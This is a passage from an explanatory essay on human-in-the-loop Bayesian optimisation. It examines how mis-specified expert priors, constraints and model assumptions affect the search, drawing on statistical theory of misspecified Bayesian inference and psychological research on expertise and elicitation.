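# The assumption that experts can correctly specify their knowledge to an optimisation algorithm, and what happens when they do not

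## What human-in-the-loop optimisation assumes about experts

Human-in-the-loop optimisation is a search for the best option in which an algorithm and a person both influence what to try next. Chemists use it to tune reactions, battery researchers to mix electrolytes, and machine-learning engineers to choose training settings for their models. The expert input may be a belief about where the best option lies, a limit on what to try, or a choice between two candidates. Most of these methods build on Bayesian optimisation, a procedure for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money and no known formula links settings to outcomes.

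### Why costly experiments need a search algorithm

A typical materials problem has 5 to 15 adjustable variables, and a single experiment can take days or weeks and cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. These figures come from *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, a tutorial for laboratory scientists by Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), who estimate that researchers explore less than 0.1% of feasible designs. One of their case studies is a catalyst with ten ingredients, which would have about 60 million possible recipes even if each ingredient had only six levels.

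The older approach to this problem is classical design of experiments, in which a statistician plans a grid or other spread of trials and then fits a curve to the results. According to *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026), its weakness is that the plan is fixed before the first result, so a surprising result can't change later trials. Bayesian optimisation uses all earlier results to choose the next trial or small batch of trials. On a reaction-tuning problem limited to 200 trials, Yu and colleagues report that it finished 9.9 points short of the optimum, compared with 47 for random search. They ran their case studies mainly on stand-in models fitted to existing data, so the comparison omits many of the problems that occur in a real laboratory.

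### One search, step by step

In this invented example, a chemist wants to find the temperature between 20 and 120 °C that gives the highest yield of a reaction. Each run takes her a day. She believes the best temperature is near 60 °C, but it is actually 95 °C. She could test every five degrees in 21 days, so she hardly needs an algorithm for this one variable. She would need one if there were ten variables, and it would work the same way.

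The unknown curve that links temperature to yield is the objective function. The search for its peak is a loop:

1. Run a few initial experiments, at random or where the expert suggests.
2. Fit a surrogate model, a probabilistic model of the objective function, to all results so far.
3. Use the model to compute, for every possible temperature, a score for how worthwhile a trial there would be. The rule for this score is the acquisition function.
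4. Run the experiment with the highest score, add the result to the data, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Its defining property is that the yields at any finite set of temperatures have a joint normal distribution. The user specifies it with two ingredients. The mean function m(x) gives the yield to expect at temperature x before any data arrive, and people often set it to a constant. The kernel k(x, x′) states how similar the outcomes at two temperatures should be. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

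k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where s is the typical size of departures from the mean and ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A long length-scale implies a slowly changing curve, a short one a bumpy curve.

Data then turn this starting distribution into an updated one, the posterior. Write X for the temperatures tried so far, y for the measured yields, K for the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried temperatures, λ for the variance of the measurement noise and I for the identity matrix. With a constant mean m, the posterior mean and variance at any temperature x are

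μ(x) = m + k(x, X) [K + λI]⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + λI]⁻¹ k(X, x).

The mean μ(x) is the model's best estimate at x, and the standard deviation σ(x) measures how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the chemist sets m to 50% yield, s to 15 percentage points and ℓ to 15 °C, and her first run, at 60 °C, gives 62%. Ignoring noise, the model now predicts 61.4% at 65 °C, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. At 95 °C it predicts 50.8%, with a standard deviation of 15.0 points, which is almost the same as before the run.

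Where should she go next? A standard acquisition function is the upper confidence bound,

μ(x) + β^(1/2)σ(x),

which adds to the estimated yield a bonus for uncertainty. The user chooses β. With β^(1/2) = 2, a trial at 65 °C scores 71.1 and one at 95 °C scores 80.7. The highest score, 82.3, occurs about 21 degrees to either side of the first run, at 39 °C and at 81 °C. Lower β^(1/2) to 0.5 and the best-scoring temperatures move in to about 51 and 69 °C, since the search now cares more about the good result it already has. Note that the data give no reason to prefer 81 to 39. A chemist would nearly always have an opinion about that.

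Researchers judge such a search by its regret, the gap between the best possible outcome and the outcome obtained. If the reaction's best yield is 90%, at 95 °C, the run at 60 °C has a regret of 28 percentage points. Summing the gaps over all T trials gives the cumulative regret R_T. Yu and colleagues state a theorem for the upper confidence bound on a finite set of options. With high probability, R_T stays below √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_T), where C₁ is a constant that depends on the noise and γ_T is the most information that T measurements could give about the objective function. For the usual kernels this bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that the objective function is a draw from the Gaussian process the user specified. So even Bayesian optimisation without an expert in the loop relies on somebody having specified the mean and the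 kernel correctly.

### Four ways in for human knowledge

Without expert input, the algorithm spends trials on options that a specialist could have dismissed at once. Souza, Nardi and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum*, say this waste drives competent users back to manual search. When they gave their method a prior centred close to the best known solution, it needed on average 15 trials to match what a standard Bayesian optimiser reached in 100. This is a large gain, but they measured it with priors they had built to be nearly right.

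Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Looping in the Human* that if the expert searches better than the algorithm, as some methods assume, manual search would beat Bayesian optimisation and there would be little reason to run the algorithm. If the expert searches worse, each trial spent on their suggestion is partly wasted. The case for combining the two therefore depends on each having information that the other lacks.

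Adachi and colleagues sort existing methods into four groups by how human knowledge enters the optimisation. The chemist's belief in 60 °C would take a different form in each.

- **A prior over the input space.** She gives each temperature a probability of being the best one, for instance a bell curve centred on 60, and the algorithm favours temperatures where the curve is high.
- **A prior over functions.** She describes the yield curve and not its peak. She might choose the kernel's length-scale, or give the Gaussian process a mean function that rises to a maximum at 60.
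- **An extra information source.** She predicts a yield for every temperature, with the highest at 60, and the algorithm treats her predictions as cheap, rough measurements to use alongside the real ones.
- **Hard constraints.** She restricts the search to the range from 40 to 80 °C.

The route she takes matters a great deal if she is wrong. A bell curve centred on 60 makes 95 an unlikely choice early on but leaves it available. Restricting the search to 40–80 excludes 95, whatever the results inside that range. Adachi and colleagues write that wrong constraints "overly limit the search space", and Souza and colleagues prefer a soft prior for the same reason. Souza and colleagues also think the second route suits most experts badly, because people often know which settings tend to work but much more rarely have a view on the statistical properties of the whole function.

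In all four routes, the expert supplies her knowledge before the search begins. She can also intervene while it runs, by rejecting a proposed trial or picking one from a shortlist. CoExBO, the method Adachi and colleagues propose, uses this kind of intervention, asking the expert to choose one candidate from each pair.

### The assumption, in a strong form and a weak one

Adachi and colleagues write that all the methods on the four routes assume "human knowledge can be well specified to the algorithm". In their abstract they go further, writing that earlier attempts at human-centred optimisers typically assume that user knowledge is "well-specified and error-free". Being error-free is a separate assumption, because a person can specify a false belief perfectly well, as the chemist does when she draws a neat bell curve around 60.

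The strong form of this assumption is that the expert's input is correct. The weak form allows the input to be wrong, but assumes that the algorithm's input format can express what the expert knows and that the data will correct any errors.

Hardly anyone defends the strong form outright, but it appears as a condition on results. Stricker and colleagues, who let an expert pick experiments from a displayed set of trade-offs, report better performance than plain Bayesian optimisation "when the expert has perfect domain knowledge". They state this condition openly and add that outperforming plain Bayesian optimisation was not their purpose.

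For much of the literature that Adachi and colleagues criticise, the weak form is the fairer reading. Souza and colleagues, who are on their list, deliberately gave their method a misleading prior that pointed towards a local optimum of a one-dimensional test function. Within 20 trials the search had left that region and found the true optimum. By design, the method gives the data more weight with every trial, on the stated assumption that the model will eventually predict better than the user. Souza and colleagues also prove that the prior stops affecting the choice in the limit of many trials. "Error-free" therefore misdescribes their assumption, and "well specified" fits better because the user must still supply a probability distribution for each variable.

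Tests with bad input have since become common. *HapBO* (2026), which takes priors that experts state in ordinary language, includes an experiment that places the prior on the worst known point of each task. The method fell behind at first, then recovered better than all but one competitor. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) compares expert, random and adversarial hypotheses. The adversarial hypotheses hurt performance, but on most tasks the method still matched NAP, a competing algorithm. In both papers, the researchers used the true answer to construct the errors. A belief in the worst point should look bad after a trial or two, but the chemist's belief in 60 °C could survive much longer because she gets a respectable 62% there. Recovery from an adversarial prior is therefore limited evidence that a method would recover from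 a plausible mistake like hers.

Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski (2026), in *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback*, go furthest in giving up the strong form. They treat the expert as an information source of unknown reliability, which may be accurate in some regions and misleading in others. Their optimiser is a neural network trained beforehand on synthetic problems, with feedback ranging from very informative to misleading. On a new problem, it compares the expert's signals with the measured outcomes and adjusts how closely to follow them. The method still keeps some of the weak form, because the expert's view must be expressed as a number for every candidate and the network was trained only on the kinds of error its designers simulated. CoExBO also keeps part of the assumption. Adachi and colleagues concede that it speeds up the search when experts have accurate comparative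 knowledge that the Gaussian process cannot access, and they call this "a strong assumption", albeit weaker than the usual ones.

### Five claims inside the assumption

The assumption combines several claims that can fail separately, though none of these papers breaks it down further. The five-part division below is made for this analysis and is not a standard taxonomy. The strong form requires that the expert is right, that she can say what she knows, and that the format can represent it. The weak form allows her to be wrong but requires that the data correct her and that they do so in time.

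1. **The expert is right.** Her knowledge is true of this system, and of the quantity that the search is maximising. Blumer and colleagues give the example of a reaction model that ignores a competing side reaction, which becomes important in only part of the design space. A chemist with such a model in her head would be reliable at familiar temperatures and wrong elsewhere. In one of their test problems the expert signal is how much of the starting material has reacted, while the goal is the yield of an intermediate product. The signal becomes misleading late in the reaction.

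2. **She can say it.** Much expertise is tacit. Adachi and colleagues describe chemists who can assess materials using information that the model lacks but who struggle to put that judgement into numbers. Our chemist may be able to look at two proposed runs and tell which is better, and still have no idea how wide to draw her bell curve.

3. **The format can hold it.** This can fail even when she expresses herself perfectly. Souza and colleagues expect most users to state a separate distribution for each variable, and the algorithm multiplies these together. Such a product cannot express "hot if the run is short, cool if it is long", because that belief concerns a combination of temperature and time. (In their own experiments the simplification cost little.) Other considerations have no obvious slot at all: Stricker and colleagues mention ease of manufacture and regulatory concerns.

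4. **Data correct the errors.** Measurements eventually override a false belief. Whether they can depends on the route it came in by. If the influence of the bell curve around 60 fades as results accumulate, the search will reach 95. If the chemist has ruled out everything above 80, it will not, however many runs she pays for.

5. **Correction comes before harm.** A theorem about the limit of many trials is small comfort to someone with a budget of ten. The harm can also be worse than wasted days. Stricker and colleagues distinguish constrained optimisation, in which the final answer must respect the limits, from safe optimisation, in which every single trial must do so with high probability. Suppose the chemist's vessel fails at 110 °C and she has told the algorithm that anything up to 120 is safe. The measurement that corrects her is the one that destroys the vessel.

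## What counts as mis-specified expert input

Expert input is mis-specified if, as encoded, it misrepresents the system or the goal in a way that matters to the search. This definition applies to what the algorithm receives, which may differ from what the chemist believes. The bell curve around 60 °C, the ban on anything above 80 and the safety limit of 120 are all errors, but they count as mis-specification only if they matter to the search. An error matters if, with the same budget, the search would find a better option or break fewer safety limits once the error was corrected.

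Statisticians use "mis-specified" differently. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) defines a model as mis-specified when the true distribution of the data lies outside the set of distributions that the prior covers. By that definition, a prior that assigns the truth a probability of one in a million is well specified, although it could ruin a search of ten runs.

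Adachi and colleagues come closer to the sense needed here when they analyse CoExBO. They count a user's belief as good if, at every option x, the true outcome f(x) satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β^(1/2)σ(x),

where μ and σ come from a model that combines the data with the belief. A bad belief satisfies the inequality only after they widen the band by the gap between the model's estimates with and without the expert. The width of the band depends partly on how confident the expert is. Apply the same test to the chemist's belief alone, with β^(1/2) = 2 and a true yield of 90% at 95 °C. If she predicts 45% there with a standard deviation of 5 points, she fails badly. With a standard deviation of 25 points she passes, since 90 is only 1.8 standard deviations away. Her best guess is equally wrong in both cases.

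### Noise, ignorance, overconfidence and sabotage

Suppose the algorithm asks the chemist for the best temperature on sixteen days. If her answers scatter by 8 °C around the right value, their average will typically be off by about 2 °C. But if they scatter around 60 °C when the right value is 95 °C, averaging only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong temperature. More answers reduce random noise, but correcting an error they all share requires measuring the reaction.

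Noisy expert input can still become mis-specified if the encoding leaves out the uncertainty. Adachi and colleagues illustrate this with a prior over the optimum that they estimate from pairwise comparisons. The estimated peak was reliable with 100 comparisons but in the wrong place with ten. πBO, an earlier method that uses such a prior as given, relied on the misplaced peak because it received no information about how little evidence supported it.

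Honest ignorance and overconfidence differ only in the width of the stated belief, and the consequences are easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose each run gave a direct reading of the best temperature, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 10 °C, and suppose the readings average exactly 95. If the chemist's prior is a bell curve centred on 60 with standard deviation τ, the estimate after n runs is

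w · 60 + (1 − w) · 95, where w = (1/τ²) / (1/τ² + n/10²).

| Stated belief about the best temperature | Estimate after 5 runs | Estimate after 50 runs | Runs until within 1 °C of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, standard deviation 30 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 4 |
| 60, standard deviation 3 | 70.9 | 88.6 | 378 |
| 60, no doubt at all | 60 | 60 | never |
| Between 40 and 80, all equally likely | 78.8 | 79.9 | never |

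The wide prior is poor advice, but it does almost no harm. The narrow one is mis-specified for any realistic number of runs, even though the data would correct it eventually. After five runs, its estimate of 70.9 °C has a misleadingly small standard deviation of 2.5 °C, and the true value is nearly ten standard deviations away. In the last row, the chemist is fairly vague about the temperature but completely certain about the limits, so the estimate moves up to the edge of the permitted range and stays there.

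Sabotage is harder to classify, because Bayes' rule has no term for motive. A saboteur who submits a bell curve around 60 does as much damage as an honest chemist who believes in it, and the data correct both at the same rate. Motive matters when the expert gives input repeatedly. An honest expert with a fixed false belief makes errors in a pattern, which an algorithm can learn by comparing her answers with the results. An expert who picks the worse of two candidates nine times in ten is as informative as one who picks the better candidate nine times in ten, if the algorithm can reverse the answers. A saboteur who sees the results can change the pattern, for instance by giving good advice until the algorithm gives it more weight, and then giving bad advice. *Principled Bayesian Optimization in Collaboration with Human Experts* treats accept-or-reject advice as possibly unreliable, which requires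 adjusting how far to trust each expert. Past accuracy is a sensible basis for that adjustment if the expert's errors are stable, but a weak one if the expert is strategic.

### What happens when every hypothesis is false

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result. Take a coin that lands heads half the time, and an algorithm that allows only two possible biases towards heads, 0.2 and 0.6. Neither is true. Bayesian updating will still move belief towards one of them, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence determines which. For a fair coin and a hypothesis q it is

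D(0.5 ‖ q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/q) + 0.5 ln(0.5/(1 − q)).

This is the average amount per toss by which the log-likelihood of the truth exceeds that of q, so a smaller value means a better fit. It is about 0.223 for q = 0.2 and about 0.020 for q = 0.6, so the log-odds in favour of 0.6 grow by about 0.203 per toss on average. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, then after 100 tosses with 50 heads the odds in favour of 0.6 are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one.

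The algorithm therefore becomes almost certain of a false hypothesis. A high posterior probability means only that the other hypotheses on the list fit the data worse. To discover that the whole list is wrong, someone has to check the most probable hypothesis's predictions against the data. If 1,000 tosses give 500 heads, this check decisively rules out a bias of 0.6, which predicts 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15.

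Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. When the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. When the model is incorrect, the set may contain several values, and belief need not settle on any of them. In a variant of the coin example, the permitted biases are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. The odds favouring 0.6 over 0.4 are then 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference keeps reaching new extremes in both directions, so belief keeps swinging between near certainty in 0.4 and near certainty in 0.6.

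Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to very large families of hypotheses, such as all smooth curves, and gave the speed at which belief concentrates near the closest one. Their theorem mainly requires that the prior put enough probability close to that hypothesis and that the family not be too complex. The complexity condition is stricter than the one for correct models. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual requirement on the prior is not enough by itself. Belief can be relied on to settle on the closest hypothesis when the list is short and has a single closest member, as with the first coin, but the flexible models that people use in practice need further conditions.

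### False assumptions that do lasting harm

Some false assumptions are harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes that measurement errors are normally distributed can still recover the right curve as data accumulate. This is reassuring for users of Gaussian processes, which usually rely on the same assumption.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied a different false assumption about noise and found much worse behaviour. In their simplest experiment, the true relation is a flat line at zero. Half the data points scatter around the line, and the other half lie at the origin with no noise. The model includes polynomials up to degree 50 and assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere. The flat line is among the hypotheses and has a substantial share of the prior. Yet with 100 data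 points, the posterior favoured wiggly, high-degree curves and predicted badly.

Bayesian updating favours hypotheses whose blended prediction gives the data high probability. This is why the posterior does not favour the flat line, even though the points at the origin seem to support it. When many wiggly curves agree near the origin and disagree elsewhere, their blend predicts small errors near the origin and larger ones further out. That matches the real noise better than any single curve with constant noise can, so the posterior favours these curves even though each is bad on its own. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. It can happen only if a mixture of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than every hypothesis on the list.

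Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment offered the model 50 possible predictors, of which only four mattered. When the noise was constant, standard Bayesian regression did very well. When half the points were at the origin, it chose models that were too complex, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when there were 100 predictors. They take this pattern as strong evidence that it would never recover with unlimited predictors, though they haven't proved it. They describe the set-up as "admittedly very 'evilly chosen'", but less extreme versions produced the same effects on a smaller scale.

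Their remedy gives the data less weight. Instead of multiplying the prior by the likelihood, it multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η, called the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives standard Bayes, and η = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Their algorithm, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for η. For each value, it goes through the data in order, updates on the points so far, computes each hypothesis's loss in predicting the next point, and averages these losses over the posterior. It then keeps the η with the lowest total loss. A blend of bad curves gains no advantage, because the algorithm scores each curve before averaging. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose η ≈ 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

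It is less clear how often this matters outside constructed examples. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in a longer technical report under the same title, wrote that the question needed further study. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) has since given real-world and simulated examples in which a learning rate other than 1 substantially outperforms standard Bayes. These are regression results, and none comes from a search that chooses its own experiments.

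Lowering η weakens the data relative to the prior, which helps when the false assumption is in the likelihood, as it was here, but makes a false expert prior harder to correct. In the simplified temperature example, η = 0.4 would raise the number of runs needed to correct the overconfident chemist from 378 to 945. In the coin example, belief would still go to 0.6, only more slowly, because changing the learning rate does not add 0.5 to the list.

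### Small priors and zero priors

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name Cromwell's rule to the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic doesn't settle. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The arithmetic behind the rule is short. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with probability 0.001, a false rival starts with 0.9, and each experiment favours the truth by a factor of three. After n experiments the odds for the truth against its rival are

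(0.001/0.9) × 3ⁿ.

This gives 0.81 after six experiments and 2.43 after seven, so the truth becomes the more probable option on the seventh. If it had started at one in a million, it would have needed thirteen. A prior a thousand times smaller requires only six more experiments because each one triples the figure. But if the truth starts at zero, it stays at zero however many experiments are run. The ban on temperatures above 80 gives them a prior of zero, whereas a bell curve around 60 still gives them some probability, however thin its tail.

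With infinitely many hypotheses, the prior needs to put enough probability in every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. A Gaussian process typically gives every individual curve probability zero, including the true one, and still learns. Grünwald and van Ommen, in their *Supplementary material*, list a shortage of prior probability near the truth as a separate way for Bayesian inference to fail. It can occur even when the model is correct, and a lower learning rate can't fix it. They add that many common priors satisfy the requirement.

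The seven-experiment calculation also assumes that somebody runs the experiments that favour the truth. An experiment on which both hypotheses make the same prediction leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose the chemist is weighing two hypotheses, both false. The first predicts that the yield peaks at 62% at 60 °C and falls to 40% at 95 °C. The second predicts 75% at every temperature. The real yields are 62% at 60 °C and 90% at 95 °C. Runs at 60 °C support the first hypothesis, which predicts them perfectly, while runs at 95 °C strongly favour the second, which misses by 15 points instead of 50. Which hypothesis fits better therefore depends on where she measures. If she accepts the first, she has no reason to leave 60 °C, and further runs there will only confirm it.

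Economists study the same loop in people who act on a mistaken model of their environment and learn from the consequences. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, point out that many general results assume the learner's action eventually converges, which it sometimes doesn't. In Bayesian optimisation, the uncertainty bonus in the acquisition function can break the loop, but only if the model is uncertain about the yield at 95 °C.

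### Three hard cases

Expert input can be well specified even when the expert's reason for it is false. Suppose a colleague of the chemist favours 95 °C because she thinks an impurity breaks down there. The impurity does not exist, but 95 °C happens to be the best temperature. If she enters only a bell curve around 95 °C, the input is well specified, because the curve is centred in the right place and leaves out her false reason. If she also encodes the reason, for example as a mean function in which the yield jumps just below 95 °C and stays high above it, the input is mis-specified, and the algorithm will waste runs at 110 °C. The same reasoning could also lead her to put the bell curve in the wrong place for a different reaction.

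**A true belief can be encoded in a form that slows the search.** Suppose the chemist knows that stirring speed, humidity and the age of the catalyst each have a slight effect on yield, and adds them as variables alongside temperature. At six levels each, the number of possible settings grows from 6 to 1,296. Her beliefs are true, but whether the encoded input is mis-specified depends on the kernel. If all four variables have comparable length-scales relative to their ranges, the kernel in effect implies that humidity matters about as much as temperature, which is false and wastes runs. If the kernel correctly gives the three additions little influence, the input is accurate but may still be unhelpful, because there is more to model for little gain. Engineers working on recycled plastics ran into this problem in practice.

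**A belief can be right on average but held too firmly.** Over her career, the chemist has seen reactions of this type peak at 60 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 15 °C. She reports the average correctly but gives a standard deviation of 3 °C. Psychologists often find that experts state ranges that are too narrow in this way. Her input is mis-specified even though her average is right, because the spread is part of what she tells the algorithm. For a reaction that peaks at 75 °C, which is ordinary in her experience, the simplified calculation leaves the estimate about 10 °C too low after five runs. If she had reported a standard deviation of 15 °C, it would be about 1 °C too low.

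## Whether experts can state what they know

A chemist who reports a standard deviation of 3 °C when her experience supports 15 is misstating what she knows. Another chemist might report exactly what she believes and be wrong about the reaction. The literature on Bayesian optimisation offers little on either problem. Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) remark in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* that earlier papers on priors over the optimum don't properly discuss how to elicit such a prior from a person. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists, statisticians and the engineers who built the first expert systems.

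### When experts are right

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition served them well. They nevertheless agreed on most points. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that intuition deserves trust when the environment contains stable links between observable cues and later events, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

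In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein draw on, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical, and that professionals have trouble recognising the limits of their own skill.

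Chemistry is regular enough to learn from experience, since a reaction repeated at the same temperature gives much the same yield. But people turn to Bayesian optimisation when trials are slow or expensive, so the expert has had few to learn from. A battery researcher who waits months to see how a cell ages gets far less feedback than a chess player. Much of what she knows must come from theory or from similar systems that were faster or cheaper to test, and it may not apply to the new system.

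Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A chemist who only runs reactions near 60 °C has a milder version of the same problem, because those results can't show whether a very different temperature would work better.

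Simple statistical formulas often do better than professionals. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, the formula did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to tasks where the cues are weak, because a formula uses weak cues more consistently than a person can. This result does not support running Bayesian optimisation without the expert, because such a formula needs a body of similar past cases and a new optimisation problem starts with almost no data.

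Kahneman and Klein conclude that experts' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, because it often reflects the coherence of the evidence rather than its quality. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible value, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate. Kahneman and Klein add that engineers and weather forecasters, who get clear feedback and are held accountable for their errors, seem better at recognising their limits. This matters a great deal for an optimiser, because the width of an expert's prior is only a measure of the expert's confidence.

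### Knowledge that resists words

In 1962 Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote that there are things "that we know but cannot tell". The standard example is a familiar face, which people can pick out among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on a face's features while attending to the whole, and cannot at the same time know those features in themselves. When they concentrate on a single feature, it loses its meaning as part of the face. If this holds for chemists, any prior they write down leaves out part of what they know, perhaps the most useful part.

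Engineers ran into the same difficulty when they built expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, held that such a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. Much of that knowledge was private to the expert, who "knows more than he is aware of knowing". *Learning Linear Causal Models* cites Feigenbaum in connection with the "knowledge bottleneck", a name for the difficulties of getting knowledge out of people and into a program.

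Feigenbaum thought that patient work could overcome the bottleneck, and his example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. Engineers worked through 100 selected cases with a lung physiologist, wrote the reasoning down as if-then rules, and tested the rules on further cases. They took the mistakes back to the physiologist, who was sometimes surprised by the gaps and inconsistencies. After less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time, they had 55 rules, which no textbook recorded. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses matched expert ones about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the engineers required. These results are good evidence that the physiologist's knowledge could be stated, but little evidence that it was correct, because PUFF's diagnoses were compared with expert opinion.

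Kahneman and Klein describe a similar recovery of unstated knowledge from nurses in intensive care for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. Both teams started from particular cases, whereas experts using optimisation software that accepts only the mean and standard deviation of a prior must start with a general summary.

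A model can sometimes recover an expert's judgement without any explanation from the expert. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein report, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians personality-test profiles from a pool of 861 patients and asked them to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales to that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It did better because it was consistent, whereas people who see the same case twice often judge it differently. Fitting a model to many of an expert's judgements can therefore remove her random errors, though not her consistent mistakes.

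### From a belief to a distribution

Statisticians have developed structured ways of turning an expert's belief into a prior. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley names two challenges: helping the expert think about uncertainty without becoming overconfident or underconfident, and building a full distribution from a few simple judgements. He and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of protocols and software.

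Suppose a facilitator wants to know what the chemist believes about the best temperature. He asks for a value that the best temperature is equally likely to be above or below, and she says 60 °C. He then asks for a value that it has a one-in-four chance of being below, and another that it has a one-in-four chance of being above, and she says 50 °C and 70 °C. SHELF treats these answers as points on her cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that the best temperature is at or below any given value. Software then fits a standard distribution through the points. In this example, a normal distribution fits exactly, with a standard deviation of 14.8 °C.

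Next the facilitator shows her what the fit implies. The software described in SHELF's *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* gives this feedback as fitted probabilities and percentiles. The normal curve gives a 2.2% chance that the best temperature is above 90 °C, a figure the chemist never stated and may find too low. A Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom passes through the same three points but gives a 5.3% chance. Both curves match every answer she gave, but the second assigns more than twice as much probability to the region that contains the true optimum. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, note that the analyst usually chooses the family of curves, so part of what enters the algorithm as the expert's prior is really the analyst's.

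Extra questions help to expose such problems. If the facilitator also asks for the 5th and 95th percentiles, the expert's five answers may not lie on any simple curve, and the software has to fit the curve that comes closest to them. Mikkola and colleagues consider it desirable to collect more answers than the curve requires, because this allows for imprecision in each answer. When there are several experts, under SHELF each first answers alone, then they discuss their reasons and agree on one set of judgements.

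Experts can state what they know about one variable, such as temperature, more easily than about several at once. Mikkola and colleagues regard the elicitation of one-variable priors as well studied, but they find that many methods for several variables are difficult to apply outside textbook examples. One such method, the Gaussian copula, needs a covariance matrix to describe how the variables depend on each other. For ten variables, the matrix has 55 distinct entries, which few chemists could supply. A more flexible method based on Gaussian processes had been demonstrated for only two variables.

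Some quantities, such as the kernel's length-scale, also mean nothing to the expert, and the usual remedy is to ask about something she could observe. In the invented example, where the Gaussian process has a mean of 50%, we could tell the chemist that a run at 60 °C gave 62% and ask what yield she now expects at 75 °C. If she says 57%, the formula for the posterior mean implies a length-scale of about 14 °C. If she says 59%, it implies about 20 °C. She can answer this question, but a difference of two percentage points, which she may barely notice, changes the model considerably.

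Users of dedicated elicitation tools are a tiny fraction of those who apply probabilistic models, according to a 2021 review by Mikkola and colleagues, and practitioners often set priors by ad hoc procedures. The reviewers blame methods that work only for particular models, software that doesn't connect to common modelling tools, and a shortage of convincing success stories, though they acknowledge that direct evidence doesn't support every part of this diagnosis. The tools have continued to develop since then, and SHELF released version 1.13.0 of its software in April 2026. SHELF's developers say that even an untrained facilitator should be able to run a competent elicitation by following the documentation carefully.

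### Overconfidence, anchoring and a test for both

Mikkola and colleagues warn that most people cannot express their knowledge as probabilities but will still give probabilities if asked, perhaps after very superficial thinking. A well-known puzzle shows how readily people accept a first answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten cents comes to mind at once. Kahneman and Klein report error rates from about 50% among students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. A few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, but a chemist estimating a 95th percentile has no such check.

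Statistical training only partly protects experts from errors of intuition. In a 1971 study by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, chose inappropriate sample sizes when they relied on intuition, even though they knew the relevant rules.

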